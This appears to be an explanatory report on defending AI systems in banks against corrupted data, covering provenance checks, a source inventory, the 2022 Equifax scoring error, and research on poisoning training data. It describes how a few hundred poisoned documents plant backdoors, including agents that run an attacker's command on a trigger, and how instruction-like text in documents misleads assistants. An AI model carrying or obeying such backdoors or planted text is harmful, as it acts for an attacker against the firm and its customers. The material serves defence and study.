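# Tracing and verifying the data that feeds AI in financial systems

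## What feeds an AI system in finance, and what counts as corrupted data

Banks, insurers and trading firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, catch fraud, trade, and keep their own computer systems running. The models need data first to learn from and then to act on. A firm produces only part of this data itself, and much of the rest comes from credit bureaus, exchanges, news agencies and public bodies, often through vendors who reformat it. The firm's data supply chain is everyone and everything that creates, changes, stores or passes on data before a model uses it.

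In a June 2026 article on AI as an instrument of financial warfare, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, claimed that hostile actors can "seed corrupted telemetry" into critical financial systems through weak data pipelines and weak records of where data came from. It also alleged that such an attack hit several Western institutions in March 2025, but called the details confidential. For such an attack to work, the attacker has to be able to write to a source that the firm reads, and the false record has to pass any checks between that source and the model. The model then has to give the record enough weight to change a decision, and the firm has to miss the change for long enough that it matters. A defender can stop the attack at any of these steps, most of which leave traces if someone kept the records.

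The question concerns most large financial firms. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, published a survey in which 86% of 196 firms reported using AI. The figure for 2024 was 75%, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and questions changed between the two surveys, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. *In data we trust?* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, reports that about 92% of a sample of 85 European Union banks used AI as of September 2025, mostly older and simpler kinds of model.

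In the UK survey, outside suppliers accounted for 39% of reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for the systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for those they had bought. When a firm buys a system, it usually has to rely on the supplier's account of what went into it.

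### One bank, three records

Suppose an ordinary mid-sized bank, which we'll call the example bank, runs a credit-scoring model, a trading agent (a program that reads prices and news and places orders within fixed limits) and an operations assistant (a language model that reads system logs and identifies faults for engineers). Credit scoring is an old use of AI, and operations and IT account for around 31% of deployments in the UK survey. The trading agent is ahead of current practice. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of the UK respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments.

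In February a customer misses an instalment on a car loan from another lender. The lender reports this to a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories and sells them, and the bureau matches the report to the customer's file by name, address and date of birth. Once a month the example bank buys a batch of files from the bureau, uses a conversion program to put them into its own format, and stores them in a database.

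The bank can then use the record in two ways. In training, its engineers give a learning algorithm several years of past applications, along with whether each applicant repaid or defaulted, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its scores fit those outcomes. In inference, or live use, the model no longer changes. When the customer applies for a credit card, a program fetches her file, the model uses it to calculate her probability of default, and the bank approves or refuses her based on that probability. Her missed payment is one of a few dozen facts that decide her application, whereas in training it is one detail in perhaps a million rows.

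If the bank approves the loan, the applicant's repayments over the next two years become a new row in a later training set. If it refuses, there are no repayments to observe, and the bank never learns whether it was right. A false record that causes refusals therefore also removes the evidence that would expose it. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes supervisors' workshops with 13 European banks that use AI for credit scoring and fraud detection, none of which let their models keep learning from new data after deployment. The sample is small, and the article warns against generalising from it. At banks that follow this practice, new data reaches a model only when someone retrains it, so retraining is a natural point at which to check the data.

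The trading agent's records are shorter-lived. An exchange publishes a trade in a company's shares at 41.20. A vendor merges this feed with those of other exchanges and passes it on, and a program at the example bank converts the message, stamps it with the time of arrival and hands it to the agent, all within milliseconds. A news vendor delivers a headline about the same company. The agent combines the two and sends an order to sell. If the order is filled, the exchange publishes that trade too, and the agent receives it as market data, as do every other firm's models. The example bank also keeps the day's prices, headlines and orders to train the agent's next version. The Atlantic Council article emphasizes this kind of loop, in which attackers create price signals and then exploit them.

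The operations assistant uses data about the bank itself. A payment server logs that its connection to the card network timed out, and a collector program forwards the log line to a vendor's cloud platform, which indexes it among billions of others. When payments slow down, an engineer asks the assistant for the cause. It retrieves the relevant lines, including this one, and proposes restarting a gateway. An outside developer trained the underlying model, so the example bank knows little about its original training data. This is the usual arrangement. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of industry respondents use internal workflows that run on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that such developers sell. But the bank later adds training data of its own. The engineer saves the assistant's diagnosis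 in the incident file, and a year later the bank fine-tunes the assistant, or trains it further, on its incident files, including any wrong diagnosis that nobody corrected.

### Telemetry and the other data that firms use

Telemetry is data that systems emit continuously about events or their own state. In finance it takes three forms. Market data consists of prices, quotes, volumes and machine-readable news feeds. Some automated trading and lending platforms get their prices through an oracle, a service that relays outside data to them. Transaction events are the messages that card payments, transfers and withdrawals generate. Each includes a time, an amount and the parties, and fraud models depend on them. System logs and metrics describe the firm's own machines. Logs are lines of text that programs write about what they have done, and metrics are numbers they record at intervals, such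 as the share of payments that failed in the last minute.

The credit file arrives in monthly batches, so it is not telemetry in this sense. This leaves more time for checks. The example bank can hold the file for a day while someone investigates an oddity, but a price delayed by a day is useless to a trading agent.

Crisanto and colleagues sort financial data by form: structured data such as balance-sheet figures, semi-structured data such as event logs, and, less often, unstructured data such as emails and social media posts. Firms collect some of it directly and buy some from others. Occasionally they generate synthetic data, artificial records that mimic the statistical properties of real ones. They also make growing use of alternative data, which includes people's digital footprints, location data and information from e-commerce platforms. The paper's list of suppliers includes vendors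 of market data, credit bureau information and fraud indicators; public agencies; and the firm's own business units. Internal suppliers are easy to overlook, but when the example bank's payments department gives its transaction history to the credit team, it is a data provider just as the credit bureau is, and the same questions apply to its data.

Financial firms rank data among their main obstacles to using AI, mostly for mundane reasons. Core banking systems often run on old mainframes that process data in batches, while mobile apps produce an event with every customer interaction, and the systems lack common definitions. Crisanto and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance and the consultancy EY in which 79% of institutions named data quality as a key barrier to putting AI into production. Within data quality, 96% pointed to noisy, late, inaccurate or inadaptable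 data, and 94% to a lack of labelled data (examples that include the right answer). A PwC survey of US firms asked a narrower question, and 41% of executives called fragmented or poor-quality data the biggest barrier to expanding AI across their workforce, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026).

Although none of these complaints concerns attackers, the problems they describe can hide an attack. If a bank's own systems already disagree about a customer's address, a change planted by an attacker would not stand out. Some of the 13 banks in the European workshops keep "golden" sources, authoritative copies that they use when records conflict. But Singh and colleagues report that only a few effectively apply data management standards to their AI models.

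### Five ways for one record to fail

People use "corrupted" for several different failures, and a check for one of them will usually miss the others. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and under what authority. Lineage is the part of provenance that records which inputs and processing steps produced a given dataset, model or output. Data has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorization since a stated moment. It has authenticity if it comes from the source it is attributed to, and accuracy if it matches the facts. The record of the missed car-loan payment can fail on any one of these counts and pass on the rest.

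| What fails | What happened | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The lender booked the customer's payment to the wrong account and reported it as missed. | The lender did send the report, nobody altered it, and its history is complete. |
| Integrity | A bank employee without permission to edit files corrected a misspelt street name. | The record is true, and the database logged the edit under her name. |
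| Authenticity | A debt collector who had bought the loan sent the report under the lender's old login. | The customer did miss the payment, nobody altered the report, and the bureau's connection log shows the real sender. |
| Provenance, apart from lineage | After merging two databases, the bank cannot say which bureau supplied the record or under which contract. | The record is true, genuine and unaltered, and the bank can list every processing step since. |
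| Lineage | The bank cannot say which of its models learned from the record. | The record is true, genuine and unaltered, and the bank knows its supplier and contract. |

The employee's correction did no harm, but the gap that let her fix a street name would also let someone else delete the missed payment. The gap in lineage also causes no harm until another failure is discovered and the bank cannot tell which models to withdraw.

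*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, quotes a broader definition of integrity that includes provenance, lineage and conformity with business rules. The narrower definition is more useful here because the failures in the table need different checks.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit in one row gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The example bank can therefore compute the hash of a credit file on the day it arrives, store the hash separately, and compute it again on the day of training. If the two hashes match, the file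 is identical to the last bit. A mismatch means something has changed, but it doesn't show what, and the cause may be as harmless as re-saving the file in another format. If an intruder can replace both the file and the stored hash, the hashes will still match. Hashes also can't safeguard authenticity on their own, although the NSA guidance credits them with doing so, because anyone can compute a hash and it doesn't show who made the file.

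A digital signature fills that gap. It is a code that lets others check who vouched for a piece of data and that the data is unchanged. The bureau holds two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives to everybody. Its software hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The example bank then runs a calculation on the file, the signature and the public key, which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. To confirm that the public key belongs to the bureau, the bank relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the owners of keys. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original version of a dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision. The same technique supports an attestation, a signed statement that a named process took stated inputs and produced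 stated outputs. An attestation could state, for example, that a particular conversion program turned the bureau's file into a particular training table.

Neither tool checks whether the data is accurate. If the lender mistakenly reports a payment as missed and signs the report, the signature will still be valid. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign false reports that pass the signature check.

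### Accident, data poisoning and false input

Most bad data is accidental. For example, an update to a conversion program might make it read pence as pounds. Data poisoning, by contrast, means deliberately inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. It can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A credit model with a backdoor might score ordinary applicants correctly but approve anyone whose form contains a particular employer code. A false input is untrue data given to a model already in use. It changes the output but not the model. For example, a fake headline might make a trading agent sell, even if the agent is working as its builders intended.

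The repair depends on which of these has happened. After an accident, the bank fixes the program, corrects the records and looks for decisions and models that the error affected, and nobody is trying to get around the fix. After data poisoning, correcting the records is not enough because the model has already learned from them. The bank has to use data lineage to find every model that used the data, then retrain each from a sound copy. Diluting the poison with extra sound data can help during training, the NSA guidance notes, but does nothing for a model that has finished training. After a false input, the model needs no repair. The bank switches to another source and reviews the decisions made while the false data was in use. It can reconsider a refused credit card, but it usually cannot reverse a trade.

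Telling the causes apart is harder than defining them. The NSA guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift (the natural movement of live data away from the data the model learned from) and abrupt change from an attack. This is a reasonable first test, but harmless changes can also be abrupt. The guidance's own list of causes of drift includes a switch of units from miles to kilometres, which happens overnight. An attacker can also move slowly on purpose. And a check that treats every jump as an attack will have a high false positive rate (the share of sound records wrongly flagged). If the example bank receives five million transaction events a day, even a 0.1% rate means about 5,000 false alarms a day for somebody to read.

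Storing false data can also corrupt the training of later models. Suppose the trading agent places a bad order because of a fake headline, and within an hour the bank notices, blocks the source and closes the position. The headline, the price move and the order are still in the archive. When engineers later train the next version of the agent on that archive, the new model learns from the headline as if it were real news. To prevent this, the bank has to mark false records in its archive when it finds them, and the training program has to account for the marks.

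## Mapping where corrupted data can enter

Before a bank can check its data, it needs a list of the data's sources. For each source that any of its models uses, in training or in live use, the bank has to record who can write to it, who vouches for it, which models depend on it, how quickly a new record can affect a decision, and what checks the record goes through first.

The people making the list should start from the models and work backwards, because most banks have a catalogue of official data sources, but it won't include a file that an engineer downloaded to fill a gap. They should ask each model's engineers which tables it was trained on and which inputs it reads now, then trace each of those back until they reach another company or a person who typed the data in. Invoices from data vendors and the firewall's record of outside addresses that the training machines contact help catch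 sources the engineers forget.

The question of who can write to a source includes people who do so indirectly. Anyone who buys a share changes the price feed, for example. To vouch for data is to accept responsibility for it by name, ideally with a digital signature. And a check belongs on the list only if it runs today, not if it merely appears in a policy document. A full inventory for the example bank might have hundreds of rows, of which these are six:

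| Source | Who can write to it | Who vouches for it | Models that depend on it | Time to a decision | Check in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau files | Lenders and debt collectors that report to the bureau; the bureau's staff and programs | The bureau, which signs each batch | Credit-scoring model (training and live use) | Up to a month | Signature, hash, permitted range for each field |
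| Application forms | Applicants and loan brokers | Nobody | Credit-scoring model (training and live use) | Seconds | Staff ask for payslips on large loans |
| Merged price feed | Anyone who trades; the exchanges; the vendor | The vendor | Trading agent (training and live use) | Milliseconds | A program rejects prices more than 10% away from the last one |
| News feed | Journalists; companies that issue press releases; the vendor | The vendor | Trading agent (training and live use) | Under a second | The vendor's login |
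| Public set of labelled headlines | The uploader; the owners of the web pages it links to | Nobody | Trading agent (training only) | Months, at the next retraining | An engineer once read a sample |
| System logs | Every program at the bank; indirectly, anyone who uses its website | The IT department | Operations assistant (live use, and training through the incident files) | Minutes | None |

The bureau's signature on the credit files is only as reliable as the bureau's control over who writes to them, although the signature makes these files seem the best protected. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) investigated this control at Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus in the United States. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax processed about 765,000 consumer disputes a month and in the vast majority accepted the lender's answer without any review.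 In some instances, lenders could send batch files that overwrote entries Equifax might already have corrected. A deleted debt could also reappear when the lender sold it to a collector, who then reported it again. Equifax neither admitted nor denied these findings.

### Entry points in training data

When the example bank buys credit histories for training, its copy doesn't change after delivery. If the bureau corrects a customer's file in May, the copy the bank bought in February still contains the error. Next year's model will learn from that error unless the bank collects and applies the corrections.

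A public dataset may have nobody who sends corrections to its users. The example bank's headline dataset came from a sharing site, where the uploader can replace the file without changing its name. An engineer who downloads it again a year later may get different rows without noticing.

Corrupted data can also enter through the labels. Somebody had to mark each headline as good, bad or neutral news for the company it mentions, and data firms often pay outside contractors by the item for such work. A tired contractor might mark everything as neutral, and a bribed one might mark bad news about one company as good. Neither changes the headlines, so a hash of the original headlines would still match. The usual check is to have two people label some of the same headlines independently and look at where they disagree. This catches carelessness well, but it won't catch a mistake in the instructions,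 because both people will have followed them.

A purchased model also needs a row in the inventory because its developer's training data shaped it. The NSA guidance warns that bad data can compromise both the model trained on it and any models built on that one. It advises buyers to ask developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" greatly weakens this certification, because a developer who never checked the data could honestly sign it.

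Customers also supply training data. Many banks text customers to ask whether they made an unusual payment, and a fraud model may later be trained on the answers. If a thief has the customer's phone and replies "yes", the model learns that the payment was normal. The NSA guidance recommends handling user feedback with the same security standards as training data. One way to do this is to hold the answers until the dispute period has passed, then drop any that a complaint contradicts.

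### Web pages that change after someone has listed them

Some of the largest public datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, which researchers use to train image models, consists of about 400 million captions, each with the address of an image. The dataset leaves out the images themselves, because copying them all would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user has to download the images, and gets whatever the owner of each address is showing that day.

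Earlier research on data poisoning had mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could alter the data in the first place, and found two ways to do it. One is to take over web addresses that their owners have let lapse. They estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. In earlier experiments, that share had often been enough to poison a model.

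The researchers bought a few lapsed addresses from each of ten of these datasets to find out whether anyone still downloaded them. They answered every request with an error message and counted the requests. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Older datasets were easier to take over because more of their addresses had lapsed. But on the day COYO-700M, another large image dataset, was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed addresses that were for sale for under $1,000 in total. Some of its early addresses had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect the dataset.

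The other route is through datasets built from periodic snapshots of pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is still there when the snapshot reaches the page stays in that snapshot for good. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have used the snapshots' predictable schedule to get false edits into the saved copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and acknowledged that Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

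They also checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the first route, by searching for addresses that had changed hands and now showed a different image. The only one they found belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. As of 2023, the attack was cheap and workable but had no known victims.

After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began to publish a hash for every image. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the download program behind about three quarters of the requests they had counted. They notified Wikipedia and suggested delaying each snapshot so that editors could clean it before release. However, three large datasets that appeared after the study first came out had no hashes.

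A strict hash check also throws away a lot of good data. The researchers had kept the original images from a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have excluded the other 1.8 million, most of which had presumably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing.

A bank is unlikely to train a credit model on captioned images, although the outside developer of its language model may well have used data from the web. The bank can also create the same weakness itself if it checks a page once and stores only the address. The example bank's headline set links to the full articles, and its training program fetches them again each time. It would be safer to save the articles and their hashes when someone reviews them, and to train only on the saved copies.

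### Entry points while a model is in use

In live use, the bank has much less time to check incoming data. A vendor's feed can be wrong because the source was wrong or because the vendor converted the data badly. Suppose a company splits each of its shares into two, so the price halves overnight. The vendor is supposed to adjust the price history to match. If it forgets, the trading agent and the models of every other firm that buys the feed receive data showing a 50% loss in value that never happened.

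The operations assistant looks up repair guides on the bank's internal wiki before it proposes a fix. Several hundred employees can edit these guides, and nobody thinks of the guides as model inputs. An outdated guide can lead the assistant to restart the wrong server. A guide can also contain text that reads like a command, and language models do not reliably distinguish information in a document from instructions they should follow. The inventory therefore needs an entry for each document collection the assistant can search, including the number of people who can edit it.

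Connected tools are services that a model calls during a task. The trading agent, for instance, gets exchange rates from an outside service and uses them directly in its calculation. The service's reply is then lost unless the bank has arranged to keep it. If a trade later looks strange, engineers who query the service again will get the current rate instead of the one the agent used. For tools, the inventory should therefore also record whether the bank stores the replies.

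Outsiders can put corrupted data into a bank's logs, even though the logs come from the bank's own machines, because programs log much of what outsiders type, such as the name in a failed login.

### Datasets that carry programs

Some file formats for datasets and saved models can include a small program that unpacks or loads the contents. When an engineer opens such a file, the program runs on the bank's machine with whatever access the engineer has. It may well run before any of the data is checked, so even a perfect test for false records would come too late. The bank should open unfamiliar datasets on a machine that holds no passwords and cannot reach the rest of the network. It should also prefer formats that can contain only data.

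The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and datasets, began with a malicious dataset, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. By then the company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or hosted applications on its site, but it was still assessing whether the breach had affected any customer data.

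This is reassuring for firms that download from the site, but it does not prove that every file was untouched. Dubach points out in a personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, that the intruder could have had write access even if no unauthorized software package was found. A bank that stored hashes of the files it used before July can compare them with the public copies. If they match, nobody has changed those files since.

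### Equifax's scoring error of 2022

In March 2022, a code change at Equifax accidentally had much the same effect that someone attacking lenders might have wanted. On 17 March, the company changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores, and some scoring models began working from a fixed date instead of the current one. This distorted any input that depended on time. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), a trade report that relied on an unnamed source, gave as examples the number of credit inquiries in the past month and the age of a person's oldest account.

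According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, fixed part of the problem on 6 April and fixed the rest on 8 April. The error lasted 22 days, and Equifax was investigating it for 17 of them.

The CFPB reported, based on Equifax's own analysis, that more than 600,000 consumers received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. It concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms as a result. In August 2022, Equifax (2022) had reported that fewer than 300,000 consumers had a score shift of 25 points or more. The figures probably differ because Equifax gave an upper limit and counted shifts in both directions, whereas the CFPB counted only decreases.

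A lender would have had trouble detecting this from outside. The scores came from Equifax and nobody had altered them in transit, so any hash or signature check would have passed. They also looked plausible, since 690 is as ordinary a credit score as 700. Checking averages would have helped little. Fannie Mae (2022), which buys mortgages from US lenders, said the error might have affected about 12% of scores based on Equifax data in that period. If each of those had dropped by 10 points, a lender's average score would have fallen by 1.2 points, which the lender could easily have mistaken for a slight change in its mix of applicants.

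Recalculation would have been more likely to catch the error. Equifax maintained that the information in its credit reports never changed. A lender that received both the report and the calculated inputs could have worked out the age of the oldest account from its opening date and checked it against the age Equifax supplied. To do this, the lender must know exactly how the bureau defines each input. Recalculation would also have protected a bank with its own scoring model, such as the example bank, because the CFPB found that Equifax had sold incorrect inputs as well as incorrect scores.

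Equifax told lenders about the error late. National Mortgage Professional reported on 27 May that the first notices had gone out about a week before, some six weeks after the fix. The official documents do not give an exact date. Fannie Mae wrote on 1 June that it had "recently" been informed, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* places the notice to lenders and insurers in the summer. A letter from members of Congress (U.S. Senate, 2022), which relied on press reports, said that lenders were still asking in August which customers the error had affected.

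By then lenders had already made loans using the wrong scores. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), a letter to lenders dated 24 June, called for corrected scores and based the price adjustments on them, but did not require lenders to reconsider whether the borrower should have got the loan. Lenders had until 31 March 2023, almost a year after the error, to complete some of these corrections, and they needed to know which score they had used for each loan. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that refunded their customers, and dozens accepted. But refunds don't help applicants whom lenders refused, who may have gone elsewhere or given up.

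Penalties followed much later. In March 2024 Equifax agreed to pay Pennsylvania $485,000 over an error that affected about 51,000 residents, and to review code that could lower consumers' scores before putting it into use. It expressly denied wrongdoing. New York settled for $725,000, with about 76,000 residents affected, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. In January 2025 the CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live scoring system. The $15 million penalty reported in the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* also covers failures in handling disputes.

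The same order describes a less famous error, also from March 2022, that duplicated disputed debts in the files of 46,400 consumers. It may be more worrying for anyone who trains models, because Equifax corrected the program on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During those seven months, a bank that bought files for training could have received the false entries even though the program had been fixed.

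### Ranking the sources

The example bank cannot improve the checks on hundreds of sources at once. A simple way to prioritize them is to grade each source from 1 to 3 on ease of writing to it, reach, and delay before discovery, then multiply the grades. Ease is 3 if anyone can write to the source, 2 if writing to it costs money, and 1 if it requires a login. Reach is 3 if bad data could affect every decision a model makes, 2 if many, and 1 if only one. Delay is 3 if the bank would probably need weeks or longer to notice the bad data, 2 if days, and 1 if hours.

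| Source | Ease | Reach | Delay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public set of labelled headlines | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| System logs | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Credit bureau files | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Application forms | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Merged price feed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| News feed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The products are useful only for ranking the sources. A product of 18 does not mean a source is twice as dangerous as one with 9, so the bank should not divide its budget in that proportion.

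The ranking is useful for finding neglected sources, such as the free set of headlines, which few banks would have guessed belongs at the top. But the ease grade considers only attackers and ignores accidents. The credit files rank in the middle because a stranger would need a login to change them, but the people at Equifax who changed the scoring code presumably had one. If the bank instead graded ease by how often the supplier changes its own programs without telling customers, the credit files might get a 3. The product of their grades would then be 27, the highest in the table.

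The price feed comes near the bottom for a different reason. The bank would notice a false price within hours, but the trading agent acts on prices within milliseconds and could place thousands of orders before anyone looked. The delay matters only relative to the time to a decision listed in the inventory, so a day may be harmless for a monthly credit file while ten minutes may be too long for a price feed.

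Grading sources one by one also hides any shared origin. Fannie Mae warned that the 2022 errors in Equifax's data could have reached lenders that bought the data through a reseller. Such a lender might have listed only the reseller in its inventory. If it had also bought directly from Equifax and compared the two sets of scores, they would have matched even though both were wrong. The inventory therefore has to name each dataset's original producer as well as its seller.

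## Estimating the damage a small corruption can do

The inventory shows the example bank where corrupted data could enter, but not how much damage it would do. Few banks have had enough incidents of their own to estimate this, so most have to use figures from experiments.

Before using a result, the bank should ask what the attacker controlled, what changed, how the researchers measured success, and how closely their setting resembles its own. An attacker who can post on social media is a more realistic threat than one who can rewrite the trading agent's instructions, and a result that assumes access to the instructions doesn't apply to an attacker who can only post. A model that has become slightly worse at everything is also a different problem from one that fails only when its input contains a trigger.

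The measure of success can also mislead. Some researchers count an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the attack's success rate by that measure is 81%. Both figures are correct, but a bank that runs a model once per loan application needs the 5% figure.

Nearly all of these experiments begin with the false record already in place. They can therefore help estimate how much damage an incident does, but not how often incidents happen.

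### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and the larger ones generally trained on more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through that text to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

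To test a trained model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is low for sensible prose and high for random words. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. They tried no number in between, so the minimum needed could be well below 250.

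The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker needs to corrupt a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of this length, which would be hard to plant unnoticed. Many people could publish 250 web pages, but they would still have to get them past the developer's filters.

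A fixed count also makes spot checks much weaker. Suppose the developer's staff read 10,000 documents chosen at random from the largest model's training text. If all documents are about equally long, the chance that they see even one of the 250 is about 1.6%. An alarm that goes off when 0.1% of the documents look suspicious would also miss them.

Adding more clean text doesn't dilute the poison, likely because the clean text never contains the trigger and so never contradicts the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example.

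The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the stage that the example bank carries out itself. The researchers fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The example bank therefore shouldn't expect to make its operations assistant safe by adding more sound incident files.

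The figure of 250 may not apply to every system. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and an engineer would notice at once if an assistant started writing it. A behaviour more useful to an attacker, such as recommending the wrong repair for one server, might need more examples. The 13-billion-parameter models were also much smaller than today's leading systems.

Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor right after the first stage of training. Developers normally go on to train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which could weaken a backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another of the researchers' backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German.

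### Whether a backdoor survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous planted behaviour, running a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They also took the models through the later stages of training, using only clean data to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

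The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of text that could appear in a user's own request, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. With an unusual trigger that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

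Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned ones on tests of general ability. A bank that tests a purchased model only on ordinary tasks would therefore have no reason to suspect it.

However, 0.1% of that training text was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, the unusual trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the exact figures are unreliable. But they suggest that a harmful action is harder to plant than gibberish. The result extends Souly and colleagues' work to later training and to a more harmful behaviour, but not to larger models.

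### Poisoned fraud and credit data

Wrong rows can also make a credit model less accurate for everyone. The percentage of wrong rows matters more in this case, because the correct rows describe similar applicants and offset the errors.

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests this on logistic regression, a simple method that banks have long used for credit scoring. Poisoning data on genuine and forged banknotes lowered accuracy by up to 29 percentage points, and the damage kept growing as the share of poisoned rows rose. With emails labeled as spam or legitimate, most of the loss had already occurred when 5% of the rows were poisoned.

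On Smarket, a dataset of daily stock market movements, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The clean model was right only 51.2% of the time, so a loss of 1.2 points would eliminate its advantage over a coin toss.

The attack could also combine values in ways that never occurred in the clean data, as long as each value stayed within its permitted range. The example bank tests each field of its credit files separately, so it would accept a row for a 19-year-old applicant who has held a mortgage for 25 years.

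*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports a test on insurance fraud detection. Poisoning reduced the model's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%, and the share of fraudulent claims it caught from 88% to 47%. The share caught is more useful for estimating losses. If a firm faces 10,000 fraudulent claims a year at £200 each, it would miss 5,300 instead of 1,200 and lose an extra £820,000.

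I would not want a bank to budget on that number, though.

Together, the reported scores imply that fraud made up about 8% of the test claims before the attack and nearly 20% after it. False labels may also have gotten into the test set, which could explain the increase. In that case, part of the measured drop comes from marking correct answers as wrong. A bank that repeats the experiment should therefore set aside a clean test set before corrupting any data.

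*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in financial technology, describes how attackers might corrupt a credit-scoring model by reversing the labels on selected past loans, so that defaults look like repayments. The model could then approve risky loans or refuse good borrowers. Because the survey describes only a possible attack, the example bank still needs to measure the effect on its own model. It can do this by reversing a known share of labels in a copy of its training data, retraining the model, and counting how many decisions change. This count matters more than the average score, because a shift of ten points, like those in the Equifax error, mainly affects applicants near the approval line.

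The bank should repeat this at several poisoning rates instead of testing one and scaling the answer down. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data grew. The damage roughly followed the power law

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, a was not a whole number, and it varied with the size of the model and the length of training.

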